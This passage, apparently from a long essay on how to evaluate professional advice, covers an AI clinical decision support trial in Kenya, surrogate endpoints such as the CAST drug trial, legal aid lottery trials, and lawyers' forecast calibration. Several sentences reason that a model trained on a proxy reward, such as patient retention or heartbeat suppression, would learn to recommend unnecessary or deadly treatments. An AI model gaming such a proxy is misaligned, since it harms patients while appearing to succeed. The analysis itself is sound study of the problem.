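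But the physicians were rating records, and AI Consult comments on records. Officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of the higher ratings may reflect the model's writing. The physicians did not know which officers had the tool, but they could still have preferred fuller notes. Measures that depended less on how the notes read did not clearly improve. Among patients with a high fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment (which could mean none) in the AI Consult arm and 46% in the control arm, a difference that chance could easily explain. Officers with the tool spent slightly less of their patients' money on antibiotics, by about 15 US cents a patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

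The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, with the rest neutral. Yet the officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, followed it in part in 573 and ignored it in 232. In 716 cases, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Even if those included all 232 cases in which officers ignored the advice, at least 484 involved officers who had followed it fully or in part, presumably leaving out something the panel thought important.

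The trial therefore tested what happens when officers receive good advice and often use only half of it. If officers had followed the advice more often, any effect on patients might have been larger, but more of the unsafe advice would also have reached patients. That would have been a serious concern with an earlier version of the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a review of 1,469 records from 2024, reports actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Officers left their notes unchanged after the model's advice in 62%.

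### Counting errors in 40,000 visits

An earlier study at Penda had produced more encouraging headlines. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits, from the notes alone. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians. (The Gates Foundation funded the later trial.)

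Both studies found better records and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared, so they agree more than the headlines suggest. In the earlier study, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said after about a week that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

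Errors were also far more common than bad results. According to Korom and colleagues, the tool prevented 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If that was a 13% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool. In the trial, only 2% of patients had a treatment failure, and the best estimate of the tool's benefit was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The comparison is rough because the studies defined their terms differently, but it suggests that perhaps one in 14 prevented errors also prevented a failure.

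It is hard to say which measure to trust more. Two physicians rated each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement on whether there had been an error was only modestly better than chance (0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real improvement, so it doesn't explain why the physicians found one, but a shared preference for thorough notes could. When Korom and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 rate the visits, its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 12.7% fewer in the physicians' ratings. They acknowledge that clinicians who had learned to avoid criticism from one language model may have received better ratings from another as a result.

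Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. After visits in which the clinician had prescribed inappropriate medication, 7.9% of patients sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% after visits with only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who were given drugs felt their needs had been met, whether or not they needed the drugs. A model rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could therefore learn to recommend unnecessary prescriptions.

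In the earlier study, the tool's effect also depended on how Penda encouraged clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians, told them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues', and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it remained at 40% among the rest. The later trial added no such incentives. A developer asking whether AI Consult works would therefore have to specify whether they mean with or without the coaching.

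### How many patients would be enough

The trial's planners hoped to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. That would have been a remarkable success for a tool that clinicians may ignore. Suppose that the true fall was from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is about what the adjusted odds ratio implies. The number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

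where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 set the same standard of proof as in the example of the two lawyers. There are now two variances in the brackets because the trial has to estimate both rates. With these figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

The trial had about 4,700 patients in each arm. And 10,800 would be enough only if each patient's result were independent of the others', which isn't so when one officer treats 90 of them. If she is unusually careful, all 90 benefit, so they provide less information than 90 patients of 90 different officers. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

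1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ measures how much more alike results are among one officer's patients than among patients in general. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which means they needed 50% more patients. The table applies this design effect to several possible improvements.

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients per arm, if independent | Both arms, with a design effect of 1.5 |
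|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,000 | 219,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 54,700 | 164,000 |

The required numbers rise quickly, but clinical officers are scarcer than patients. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year with only a little over 100 officers. The planners assumed a design effect of 1.5, which at 90 patients per officer implies an intracluster correlation, ρ, of about 0.0056. However many patients each officer sees, the trial's effective sample size cannot exceed the number of officers divided by ρ, which for 103 officers is about 18,000 independent patients. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% takes 21,600. On the planners' assumption, these officers could have enrolled patients indefinitely without reaching the usual standard. At 90 patients each, and allowing for some loss to follow-up, the trial would have needed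 about 400 officers.

The last row of the table is close to the rate of severe events in the trial, where 17 patients in the control arm and 14 in the AI Consult arm died or went into hospital. Agweyu and colleagues write that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. Their source is a personal communication from Sam Watson and Jishnu Das, two academics whom the trial's sponsor hired to calculate the cost of adding severe events as a main outcome. The simulations are not set out in the paper, but the simple formula gives a similar figure, about 109,000 before any allowance for clustering. The team decided not to extend the trial. (NPR attributes a figure of 139,000 to Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, and connects it with treatment failures in general, where the paper mentions only rare severe events.)

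### What fifteen years cost

A larger budget couldn't have made the ProtecT trial of prostate cancer much quicker, because most of the men who would die of the disease took more than ten years to do so.

*Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, the 2023 report by Hamdy and colleagues, describes a trial that recruited men through blood tests beginning in 1999. Doctors tested 82,429 men over ten years and found localised cancer in 2,664, most of whom joined the trial. The trial showed little about deaths at a median of ten years, when about 1% of the men in each group had died of prostate cancer, according to *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*. The cancer had progressed or spread in 2 to 3% of men after surgery or radiotherapy, compared with 6% under monitoring.

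After five more years of follow-up, the cancer had still spread about half as often in the treated men, but the difference in deaths remained small enough to be due to chance. The death rate after radiotherapy, 2.9%, lay between those for surgery and monitoring. The longer follow-up therefore did not confirm that treatment saves lives, as someone using spread as a proxy for death could have concluded earlier. The proxy may yet prove right, since the men are still being followed and some of those whose cancer has spread will die of it. Spread is also bad in itself, even if it doesn't affect survival. But an adviser who recommended surgery in 2001 to prevent death would still not know, more than two decades later, whether the advice was right.

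Meanwhile, MRI has changed what monitoring involves, so the results no longer apply directly to men choosing monitoring today. Trials of AI tools go out of date much faster. The Kenyan trial used the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for their time, since newer models are likely to reason better.

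### A proxy that pointed the wrong way

Outcomes can take so long to appear that medical researchers often judge treatments by a proxy, called a surrogate endpoint. For example, they measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour size instead of survival. The best-known warning about this practice comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose main results Echt and colleagues published in 1991.

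After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasonably inferred that the drugs would also prevent the deaths, and many prescribed them for that reason. A doctor could even check that a drug was suppressing the extra beats by recording the patient's heartbeat before and after treatment.

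CAST tested this inference. Before randomising anyone, the researchers gave each patient a drug and confirmed that it suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on an active drug or take a placebo. So everyone who received the drugs encainide or flecainide in the main comparison had already improved on the proxy measure. The drugs more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

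Doctors hadn't noticed the harm because heart attack patients sometimes die suddenly even without the drugs. In the trial, 26 patients died on placebo. A doctor who lost a patient on flecainide would naturally have blamed the disease, and the patient's recordings would have shown the drug suppressing irregular heartbeats as intended. A language model trained with that suppression as its reward would have learned to recommend the drugs, and more data would only have made it more confident.

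CAST also addressed a question well suited to a trial. The outcome was death, which no panel had to interpret, and the effect was so large that, by the formula above, a trial would need fewer than 400 patients in each arm. Trials work less well when the effect is small, the event is rare or the result takes a long time to appear. But they can reveal a large, early harm within months, even one that the whole profession has missed.

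Some proxies are less misleading than this one. In ProtecT, spread and deaths from prostate cancer at least pointed in the same direction. But researchers could distinguish the two cases only through a trial that measured deaths, so someone has to wait for the real outcome at least once before others can use the proxy safely. Even then, the proxy is safe only for treatments that work in much the same way. A different drug might suppress the same heartbeats but have different side effects.

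### Randomising the offer of a lawyer

Legal researchers have run far fewer trials, partly because it seems unfair to deny someone a lawyer by lottery. But legal aid offices often have more applicants than they can represent, and a lottery is a defensible way to choose among them. D. James Greiner of Harvard Law School and his colleagues used such lotteries to run several trials in Massachusetts.

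The first trial concerned unemployment benefits. After the state rules on a worker's claim, the worker or the former employer can appeal to an administrative law judge. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied 207 people who asked for help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent clients under the supervision of qualified lawyers. A lottery determined who was offered representation. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether the claimant won, but it prolonged the case by about two weeks on average, which matters to someone without a wage.

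The second trial dealt with evictions. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, randomly offered some tenants a legal aid provider's staff lawyer to take on the whole case. About two thirds of those given this offer kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others.

The same team had run another eviction trial in a different court. In *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012) report no statistically significant evidence that an offer of full representation there affected who kept the home or the money involved. The type of case can't explain why the two eviction trials had different results, so these trials don't show simply that lawyers help tenants and not the unemployed.

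Sample size is part of the answer. If the lottery had split the 207 benefit claimants evenly, each group would have had about 103. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes, reports that claimants across the state won 47% of the appeals they brought themselves and 75% of those their employers brought. A trial of this size could reliably detect a rise from 75% to about 90%, but detecting a rise to 80% would take nearly 1,100 claimants per group. The trial would probably have missed an improvement of one extra win in 20 cases, which would be well worth having, particularly from a free lawyer.

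The eviction trial with the large effect was even smaller, with 129 cases in J-PAL's listing. But the formula requires only 31 cases per group to detect a difference as large as that between one third and two thirds. The other eviction trial had 184 cases, according to J-PAL, enough to detect a gap of about 20 percentage points but not one of ten. Its result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit, though one as large as in the first trial is unlikely.

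The effect of a lawyer also depends on what the lawyer replaces, as Holland's point about effects in general implies. In the trial with no clear effect, every tenant attended a class of one to two hours on the eviction process. Those who were not offered full representation could also see a "lawyer for the day", who helps people at the courthouse on the day of their hearing without taking on the rest of the case. That may be much of what a tenant needs. People who are offered a lawyer can also decline, and those who lose the lottery can look for help elsewhere.

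*Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy comparing the two eviction trials, reports that the lawyers and their clients differed too. The provider with the large effect looked for suitable tenants, screened them and litigated aggressively, while the other waited for tenants to come forward and concentrated on brokering deals. People who find their own way to a legal aid office may be better at defending themselves without a lawyer, which would leave the lawyer less to add. Or confrontation may work better against landlords. Nobody randomised the style of lawyering or the choice of clients, so the trials can't show which explanation is right. Greiner and Pattanayak warn against both overgeneralising and undergeneralising from their result.

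Legal trials have a further limitation that drug trials mostly lack. A trial that gives some tenants a lawyer measures the effect of representation while most other tenants go without it. A landlord who meets one aggressive lawyer in a month may give up quickly and move on to the next case. If every tenant had such a lawyer, he might hire a better one himself, screen tenants more strictly or refuse to settle. A city that offered everyone a lawyer, or a company that gave every tenant the same AI adviser, could therefore get a quite different result.

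### From a policy to a piece of advice

All these trials compare policies, such as giving officers AI Consult, continuing a drug or offering tenants a lawyer. They measure each policy's average effect on participants, using an outcome the researchers agreed on beforehand. When the effect is large and the outcome can be observed soon, such trials provide the most reliable knowledge anyone has about professional advice. CAST shows how badly a profession can go wrong without them.

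Trials provide very little data for training a model, though. The Kenyan trial recorded the results of more than 9,000 patients and produced a single comparison on its main outcome, whereas even the small grading model of Su and colleagues needed many thousands of judged answers. A developer could use a trial to choose between two finished versions of a medical model, or to check that a new one does no obvious harm, but not to score the thousands of answers from which the model learns. To find out whether particular red alerts were good advice, the Kenyan researchers asked physicians rather than looking at what happened to those patients.

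The agreed outcome may also differ from what a participant wants. Death was a bad outcome for every patient in CAST, but a tenant may prefer to give up a damp flat in return for three months' rent, and the eviction trial would count her as having lost her home. ProtecT reported deaths, spread and side effects separately, and left each man to weigh them.

Researchers could conceivably run a randomised trial of the decision facing the client with the $80,000 offer. Insurers' first offers are common enough that researchers might persuade 2,000 injured people to let a lottery decide whether their lawyers recommend accepting or refusing. Suppose that those advised to refuse ended up with $10,000 more on average. Some of them would have lost in court and received nothing, and the researchers couldn't say which of them should have settled. The client's lawyer would be right to tell her about the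 result, but he would still have to judge how her injuries, witnesses and need for money compare with those of the 2,000.

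## Court records and lawyers' forecasts

Courts have recorded the results of disputes for centuries, but their records are much less complete than they look. The people in a dispute largely decide whether a court ever rules on it, and they can keep most other outcomes secret. This limits how well a developer can judge legal advice by looking up what happened in similar cases, and few lawyers will ever take part in a randomised trial that could test the advice instead.

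### What the records leave out

Around two-thirds of lawsuits in the United States settle, according to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025), a review of research on which cases go to trial. Judges end many of the remaining cases without a trial, for example because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Settlement is much less common in some other countries. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) gives a rate below 25% for Taiwan and above 60% for the US federal courts. These rates exclude the many disputes that people settle before filing a lawsuit.

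The court file of a settled case may show only that the case ended. The parties often agree to keep the amount confidential, so researchers need unusual access to learn it. One team compared settlements with trial awards in New York City using confidential closing statements from cases in which the lawyer's fee was a share of the money recovered.

Even a researcher who knows the settlement amount usually doesn't know what the lawyer advised. Attorney-client privilege generally allows a client to keep her conversations with her lawyer secret, even from a court. If the client with the road accident claim settles for $80,000, her lawyer may have recommended accepting it or urged her to hold out for more. A program that learned from the settlement would treat both kinds of advice the same.

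Advice that prevents a dispute leaves no court record. If a lawyer rewrites a lease so clearly that the landlord and tenant never quarrel over repairs, no judge will hear about it. Court records leave out such leases, so they can't show whether a clause that appears in a thousand lawsuits is badly drafted or just appears in a million leases.

### Which disputes go to trial

Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Their model starts from an older account of settlement, in which each side compares an offer with what it expects from a trial. If they are right, the missing cases matter more than they would if the sample were random.

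Take the client again, with $200,000 at stake and trial costs of $30,000. Her lawyer puts her chance of winning at 60%, so a trial is worth $90,000 to her and she won't accept less. Suppose that the insurer would also spend $30,000 on a trial but puts her chance at only 25%. It expects to lose $50,000 on average plus its costs, so it will pay at most $80,000. No amount suits both sides, and they go to trial. In general, they do so when

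P₁ − P₂ > (C₁ + C₂) / J

Here P₁ and P₂ are the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C₁ and C₂ are their trial costs, and J is the amount at stake. (Priest and Klein also subtract the cost of settling.) In the example, the right-hand side is 60,000/200,000, or 0.30, and the estimates differ by 0.35.

A trial therefore requires a large enough disagreement about the plaintiff's chances. Priest and Klein's contribution was to work out where such disagreements arise:

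1. Imagine every dispute as a point on a line, according to how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is also a point on the line. The plaintiff wins if the defendant's carelessness reaches it, and loses otherwise.
2. Both sides know the standard, but neither knows exactly where their own dispute lies. Each makes an estimate with a random error, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the truth.
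3. Each side turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win, allowing for the possible error.
4. They settle if any amount would suit both, and otherwise go to trial.

Suppose the two sides' estimates differ by one standard deviation, the usual measure of the spread of the errors. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the legal standard, she thinks she has a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant thinks she has a 16% chance. That difference of 34 percentage points is enough for a trial in our example. But if her estimate is three standard deviations above the legal standard and the defendant's is two, they put her chance at 99.9% and 97.7%. She would want at least $170,000, and the insurer would pay up to about $225,000, so they settle. They disagree just as much about the facts, but the disagreement hardly affects what either side expects from a jury.

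Close cases are therefore more likely to go to trial. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the cases that still go to trial fall closer to the legal standard, with about half on each side, and the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%.

Suppose, for example, that plaintiffs in one area of law would win 800 of 1,000 disputes if all of them went to trial, while plaintiffs in another area would win only 200 of 1,000. In each area, 900 of the disputes have a clear result, and the parties settle. The other 100 are close and go to trial, and plaintiffs win 50 of them. Anyone who looked only at the trials would think the two areas equally favourable to plaintiffs.

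The same reasoning applies to a lawyer's skill. A lawyer who is unusually good at finding evidence strengthens all her clients' claims. If her opponents notice, they will settle the claims that used to be close, and her weaker claims will become the close ones that go to trial. She may still win only half her trials, even though her clients do better than other lawyers' clients, because most of the improvement is in settlements that nobody else sees.

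The model assumes that both sides' errors are independent, equally large on average and not biased in either direction. It also assumes that both sides care only about the average sum of money and always settle if they can find an amount that suits them both. Finally, it assumes equal stakes, so the defendant stands to lose exactly what the plaintiff stands to gain. But a surgeon accused of malpractice may lose his reputation as well as the damages, which gives him a reason to settle any claim he might well lose and fight only those he expects to win. Priest and Klein predicted that when defendants have more at stake in this way, plaintiffs would win fewer than half of the trials.

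### What later tests found

Researchers have largely confirmed that tried cases differ from settled ones, though not always in the same way. Klerman and Lee consider a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello perhaps the best test. Experts reviewed the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't, so weak claims were overrepresented at trial.

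Klerman found the opposite in private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled, so he could see how the settled cases would have ended. Juries found the defendant guilty in 37% of the settled cases and 82% of the others. The New York team, which included both Klerman and Lee, found almost no difference between the average settlement and the average value of going to trial. To correct for selection, a developer would therefore need to know its direction in the cases at hand, which requires information about settled cases that is usually missing.

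The 50% prediction has a more mixed record. Nearly all studies of tried cases find some other win rate, but most don't test the prediction fairly, since it is exact only when the parties' stakes are equal and their forecasts are almost perfect. Joel Waldfogel tested it more fairly in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* by comparing types of case and judges with different trial rates. Plaintiffs won close to half the trials where only about one case in ten was tried, but their win rate varied widely where trials were common. Chang and Hubbard found a broadly similar pattern in about half a million records from Taiwan. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, Waldfogel and Peter Siegelman tested the model's predictions about trial rates and win rates together, and the model fitted four of six types of case.

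Other economists think cases go to trial because one side knows more than the other. Suppose a driver was looking at his phone before a crash and has told only his insurer. That insurer will be keen to settle, while an insurer whose driver was careful will be more willing to go to trial. Defendants then win a larger share of trials than they would if every case were tried. In such models, any win rate is possible, depending on the mix of disputes.

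Priest and Klein also went too far in suggesting that we can learn nothing about the law or the quality of cases from win rates. Because only about 1% of disputes went to trial, they believed that about 99% settled, overlooking the many cases that judges decide on motions. The settlement rate is two-thirds, so selection is only partial. Siegelman and John Donohue expected people to bring weaker employment discrimination claims during recessions, when new jobs are hard to find, and plaintiffs did win less often then. A change in win rates can therefore be informative. But we can still learn little about two lawyers' advice by comparing their trial records unless we know which cases each of them settled, and for how much.

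### How the other side changes the problem

An opponent creates a further difficulty, because the best advice depends on how the other side will react to it. Suppose that the client's true chance at trial is 50%, so that a trial is worth $70,000 to her on average and $80,000 looks like a good offer. Her lawyer tells her to refuse it anyway and demand $100,000. The insurer will either pay or withdraw its offer and go to trial. If q is the chance that it pays, this advice is worth

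100,000q + 70,000(1 − q)

dollars, which is more than $80,000 if q is above one third.

The value of q depends on what the insurer's driver has admitted, how much the insurer's lawyers charge, and whether the insurer wants a reputation for never giving in, so the client's medical records and the police report don't determine it. Two clients with identical injuries could make the same demand on the same advice, and one might receive $100,000 while the other ended up in court.

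Now suppose that insurers have paid in half of such cases, making the advice to refuse worth $85,000, and a developer trains a model that gives it to every injured person. Before the model, most of the clients who refused had strong evidence, so a refusal warned the insurer. When everyone refuses, a refusal no longer indicates strong evidence, and insurers have less reason to pay. If only a fifth of them do, the advice is worth $76,000 and the client should have taken the offer. The developer's records were accurate when they were made, but the advice stopped working because so many people followed it.

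An insurer could also study the model directly. If it found that the model always recommends accepting $80,000 for a certain injury, it would have little reason to offer more. The model could then vary its advice, and the insurer could adjust again. These figures are invented, and real insurers may adapt slowly or not at all. Results from before the model came into use can't show whether they would adapt, and neither can a small trial, just as a trial with a few tenants can't show what landlords would do if every tenant had a lawyer.

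This difficulty is most serious for advice about bargaining, where a lawyer might otherwise have learned most from experience. It doesn't affect advice about appeal deadlines, for example, because an opponent can't change them.

### What 481 lawyers predicted

A lawyer's advice to settle or refuse usually contains a forecast, such as a 60% chance that the client will win. Researchers can check forecasts more easily than advice, by comparing many forecasts with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

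For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked lawyers across the United States to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer gave the case a code name to protect the client's confidentiality, stated the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimated the chance of achieving that result or better. The researchers telephoned the lawyers after the cases were due to finish. They obtained results from 481 of the 859 lawyers, and the other results were missing mainly because trials had been postponed.

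On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of success, and 57% of them succeeded. This looks like mild overconfidence overall, but the errors were larger at both ends of the range.

| Lawyer's stated chance | Number of lawyers | How the results compared |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45% | 65 | Too pessimistic: average forecast 27%, success rate 48% |
| 46–55% | 97 | Close to the forecasts |
| 56–65% | 65 | Close to the forecasts |
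| 66–75% | 119 | Too optimistic |
| 76–85% | 80 | Too optimistic |
| 86–100% | 55 | Too optimistic |

In general, the more confident the lawyers were, the more they overestimated their chances. Among highly confident lawyers in civil cases, the average forecast was 81% and the success rate was 63%. The forecasts had some value, since confident lawyers succeeded more often than pessimistic ones. But the average forecast was 54 percentage points higher for the highly confident group than for the most pessimistic lawyers, while the success rate was only about 15 points higher.

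Experience didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice gave an average forecast of 63% and succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 65% and 57% for the others. More experienced lawyers may take harder cases, which could hide an improvement. Lawyers may also learn less from their results than we would expect, because they remember some of their failures as successes. When the interviewers asked them whether they had achieved their minimum goals, without reminding them what those goals were, 66% said yes.

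Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also tried to make the lawyers more realistic by asking 212 of them, before they gave a forecast, to think of reasons they might fail. The lawyers mentioned weak evidence, unpredictable juries and unattractive clients, though 18 couldn't or wouldn't name a single reason. The group's average forecast was 64.3%, the same as that of the lawyers who gave no reasons beforehand.

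The study could check these forecasts without knowing what would have happened under different advice, which is a considerable advantage. But this also means that it didn't check the advice. Suppose that the client's lawyer sets a minimum goal of $20,000, gives himself a 95% chance of achieving it, and settles for $25,000. If he does this with every client he may be perfectly calibrated, and every client will have lost a good deal of money. Since 59% of the cases in the study ended in a settlement, many of the lawyers had some control over whether their own forecasts came true. (A weather forecaster, as Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues point out, can't make it rain.)

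A lawyer can also be well calibrated while knowing little that is useful. A lawyer who gave every case in the study a 57% chance would have been right on average, but she couldn't have told any client whether his case was stronger than another. Even with a forecast that distinguishes well between cases, a client deciding what to do has to consider how badly getting nothing would hurt him.

### How quickly taking a side affects judgment

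The survey can't show why the lawyers were overconfident. A lawyer may choose a case because she already thinks it is strong, and a client who consults several lawyers may hire the most optimistic one. Researchers have to assign the sides at random to find out whether representing one side is enough to distort a forecast.

In the 1990s, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and their colleagues ran experiments, described in Spamann's *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), in which students played one of the parties in a dispute about facts. After half an hour of preparation, the students tended to overestimate the strength of their own case, and as a result some pairs failed to settle. Another team replicated the finding in 2019.

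Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School tested whether this also happened to people acting as lawyers in an argument about the law. Between 2016 and 2019, 391 law students took part in a classroom exercise about a real insider trading case. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one played a Supreme Court justice. The students then predicted who would win. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. In most classes, the students had learned their side no more than 40 minutes earlier.

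Detecting this bias didn't require a right answer, and there was none because the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case. Because the students were randomly assigned, about the same share of each group would have predicted a win for the government if they had judged the case neutrally, so at least one group must have been wrong. The method can't show which group was further from the truth, or by how much. A 30-point difference could also occur even if 70% of the students had no bias.

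In two of the semesters, a random half of the students read a reminder to make their predictions as a "neutral, sober observer". The difference between the two sides was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among those who received their roles in class and did not see it. This is weak evidence that reminders don't work, because the margin of error on the first figure was also 26 points. But it doesn't support the hope that lawyers can be neutral simply by trying.

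Other methods have done better in the laboratory. Babcock and her colleagues eliminated the bias by having participants write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Puzzlingly, much the same exercise failed with the 481 practising lawyers. They had real clients and had worked on their cases for longer, which may have made them harder to persuade. They may also have listed sensible reasons for doubt without changing a number they had already settled on.

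If real lawyers have this bias, Priest and Klein's assumption of unbiased errors is wrong, and the bias can change which cases go to trial. Suppose a client has a 50% chance of winning, but her lawyer puts it at 66% and the insurer's lawyer puts it at 34%. That 32-point difference is enough to send them to trial over a claim that two neutral lawyers would have settled. Chang and Hubbard tentatively conclude that optimism explains the Taiwanese data better than secret information held by one side.

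### The case within a case

Courts sometimes have to decide what would have happened if a lawyer had acted differently. A client who sues her former lawyer for malpractice must usually prove that he was negligent and that his negligence harmed her. If he missed the deadline for filing her claim, for example, she has to show that she would have won it, which lawyers call proving the "case within a case".

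Justice Maureen O'Connor (2008), writing for the Ohio Supreme Court in *Environmental Network Corp. v. Goodman Weiss Miller, L.L.P.*, explained that the client and the former lawyer try all the issues from the original dispute, with the lawyer in the original defendant's place. The lawyer who once argued that the claim was strong therefore has to argue that it was weak. Judge Adkins noted in a Maryland case that the new court also takes over the role of the original court.

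In the Ohio case, a waste company and its associates claimed losses of almost $5.4 million from two other companies but faced claims of about $3.75 million. They settled on the second day of trial. The agreement cancelled a debt and provided $40,000 towards their legal fees. They later sued their law firm, saying that it had forced them to settle and that they would have done better by finishing the trial. A jury agreed and awarded them more than $2.4 million.

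The Ohio Supreme Court overturned the award. It accepted that the firm had committed malpractice, because that finding was not part of the appeal, but held that the clients also had to prove that they would have won the original case and received more than the settlement gave them. One of their experts had assumed that their claims were valid. He had not read the pleadings, the documents that set out each side's claims, and didn't know about some of the claims against the clients. Justice Pfeifer, dissenting, thought the clients had presented ample evidence of their losses. So a jury and several judges considered the same evidence and couldn't agree on whether the settlement had been a bad one.

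A reconstruction like this relies on whatever evidence survives and on experts to interpret it. The law firm Marshall Dennehey describes a case in which the client's new lawyer hired a retired judge to testify that the client would have obtained a good settlement or won before a jury. Hinshaw's *Causation Expert Required in Case-Within-a-Case* summarises another, in which a couple sued their lawyers after their injury claims over a car accident were dismissed. A Texas court required the couple to call a medical expert in the suit against their lawyers to show that the accident had caused their injuries.

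According to Plaintiff Magazine, the new jury's task is to determine objectively what the result should have been. It doesn't try to guess how the original jurors would have voted, which is sensible because nobody knows who they would have been. But the court is then replacing the missing outcome with a new judgment about the merits, and no later event can show whether the original jury would have agreed.

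The problem is harder when the result depended on what an opponent would have accepted. In *Viner v. Sweet* (Supreme Court of California, 2003), a couple who had sold much of their stake in an audiobook company sued the lawyer who negotiated the final contracts. A jury found him and his firm negligent on seven points and awarded more than $13 million, which an appeal court reduced to about $8 million. The couple hadn't tried to prove that the buyer would have agreed to better terms. The appeal court thought such proof unnecessary, partly because requiring it would make a jury consider a nearly endless series of "what-ifs" about the negotiation.

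The Supreme Court of California disagreed, holding that the couple had to show that without the negligence they would have got a better deal or been better off with no deal. They didn't need the buyer to admit that it would have accepted other terms, and could rely on indirect evidence that it more likely than not would have. The question is hard to answer, as the appeal court said, but without an answer the lawyer might have to pay for terms that no buyer would have offered.

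English courts deal with the uncertainty differently. A retired miner settled a claim for a hand condition in 1999, then sued his solicitors, arguing that with competent advice he would also have claimed for help with gardening, decorating and other household tasks. In *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a client must prove that he himself would more likely than not have acted as he says, but that what other people would have done can count as a lost chance. The miner lost because the trial judge found that he could still do the tasks without help, so he couldn't honestly have made the claim. The final decision came almost 20 years after the settlement.

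The two approaches can produce very different awards. Suppose a lawyer's mistake deprives a client of a $200,000 claim that she had a 40% chance of winning. If she has to prove that she would probably have won, she gets nothing. If the court values the lost chance, she gets $80,000, leaving aside costs. With a 60% chance, she would get $200,000 under the first rule and $120,000 under the second. Valuing the chance seems fairer to clients whose claims were uncertain, but someone has to estimate that chance. If the estimate comes from a lawyer with a stake in the answer, it is the kind of forecast that the 481 lawyers often got wrong, and there will be no verdict to check it against.

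## Studies in which several experts judge the same case

When nobody can see how advice turned out, people usually rely on an expert's opinion of it. The Kenyan researchers asked physicians to rate notes and alerts, and courts ask expert witnesses what a lost claim was worth. One way to judge how much to trust such opinions is to give several experts the same case and count how often they agree. This doesn't require waiting for an outcome, but experts can agree and all be wrong, or disagree without any of them having made a mistake.

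### Physicians grading the same answer

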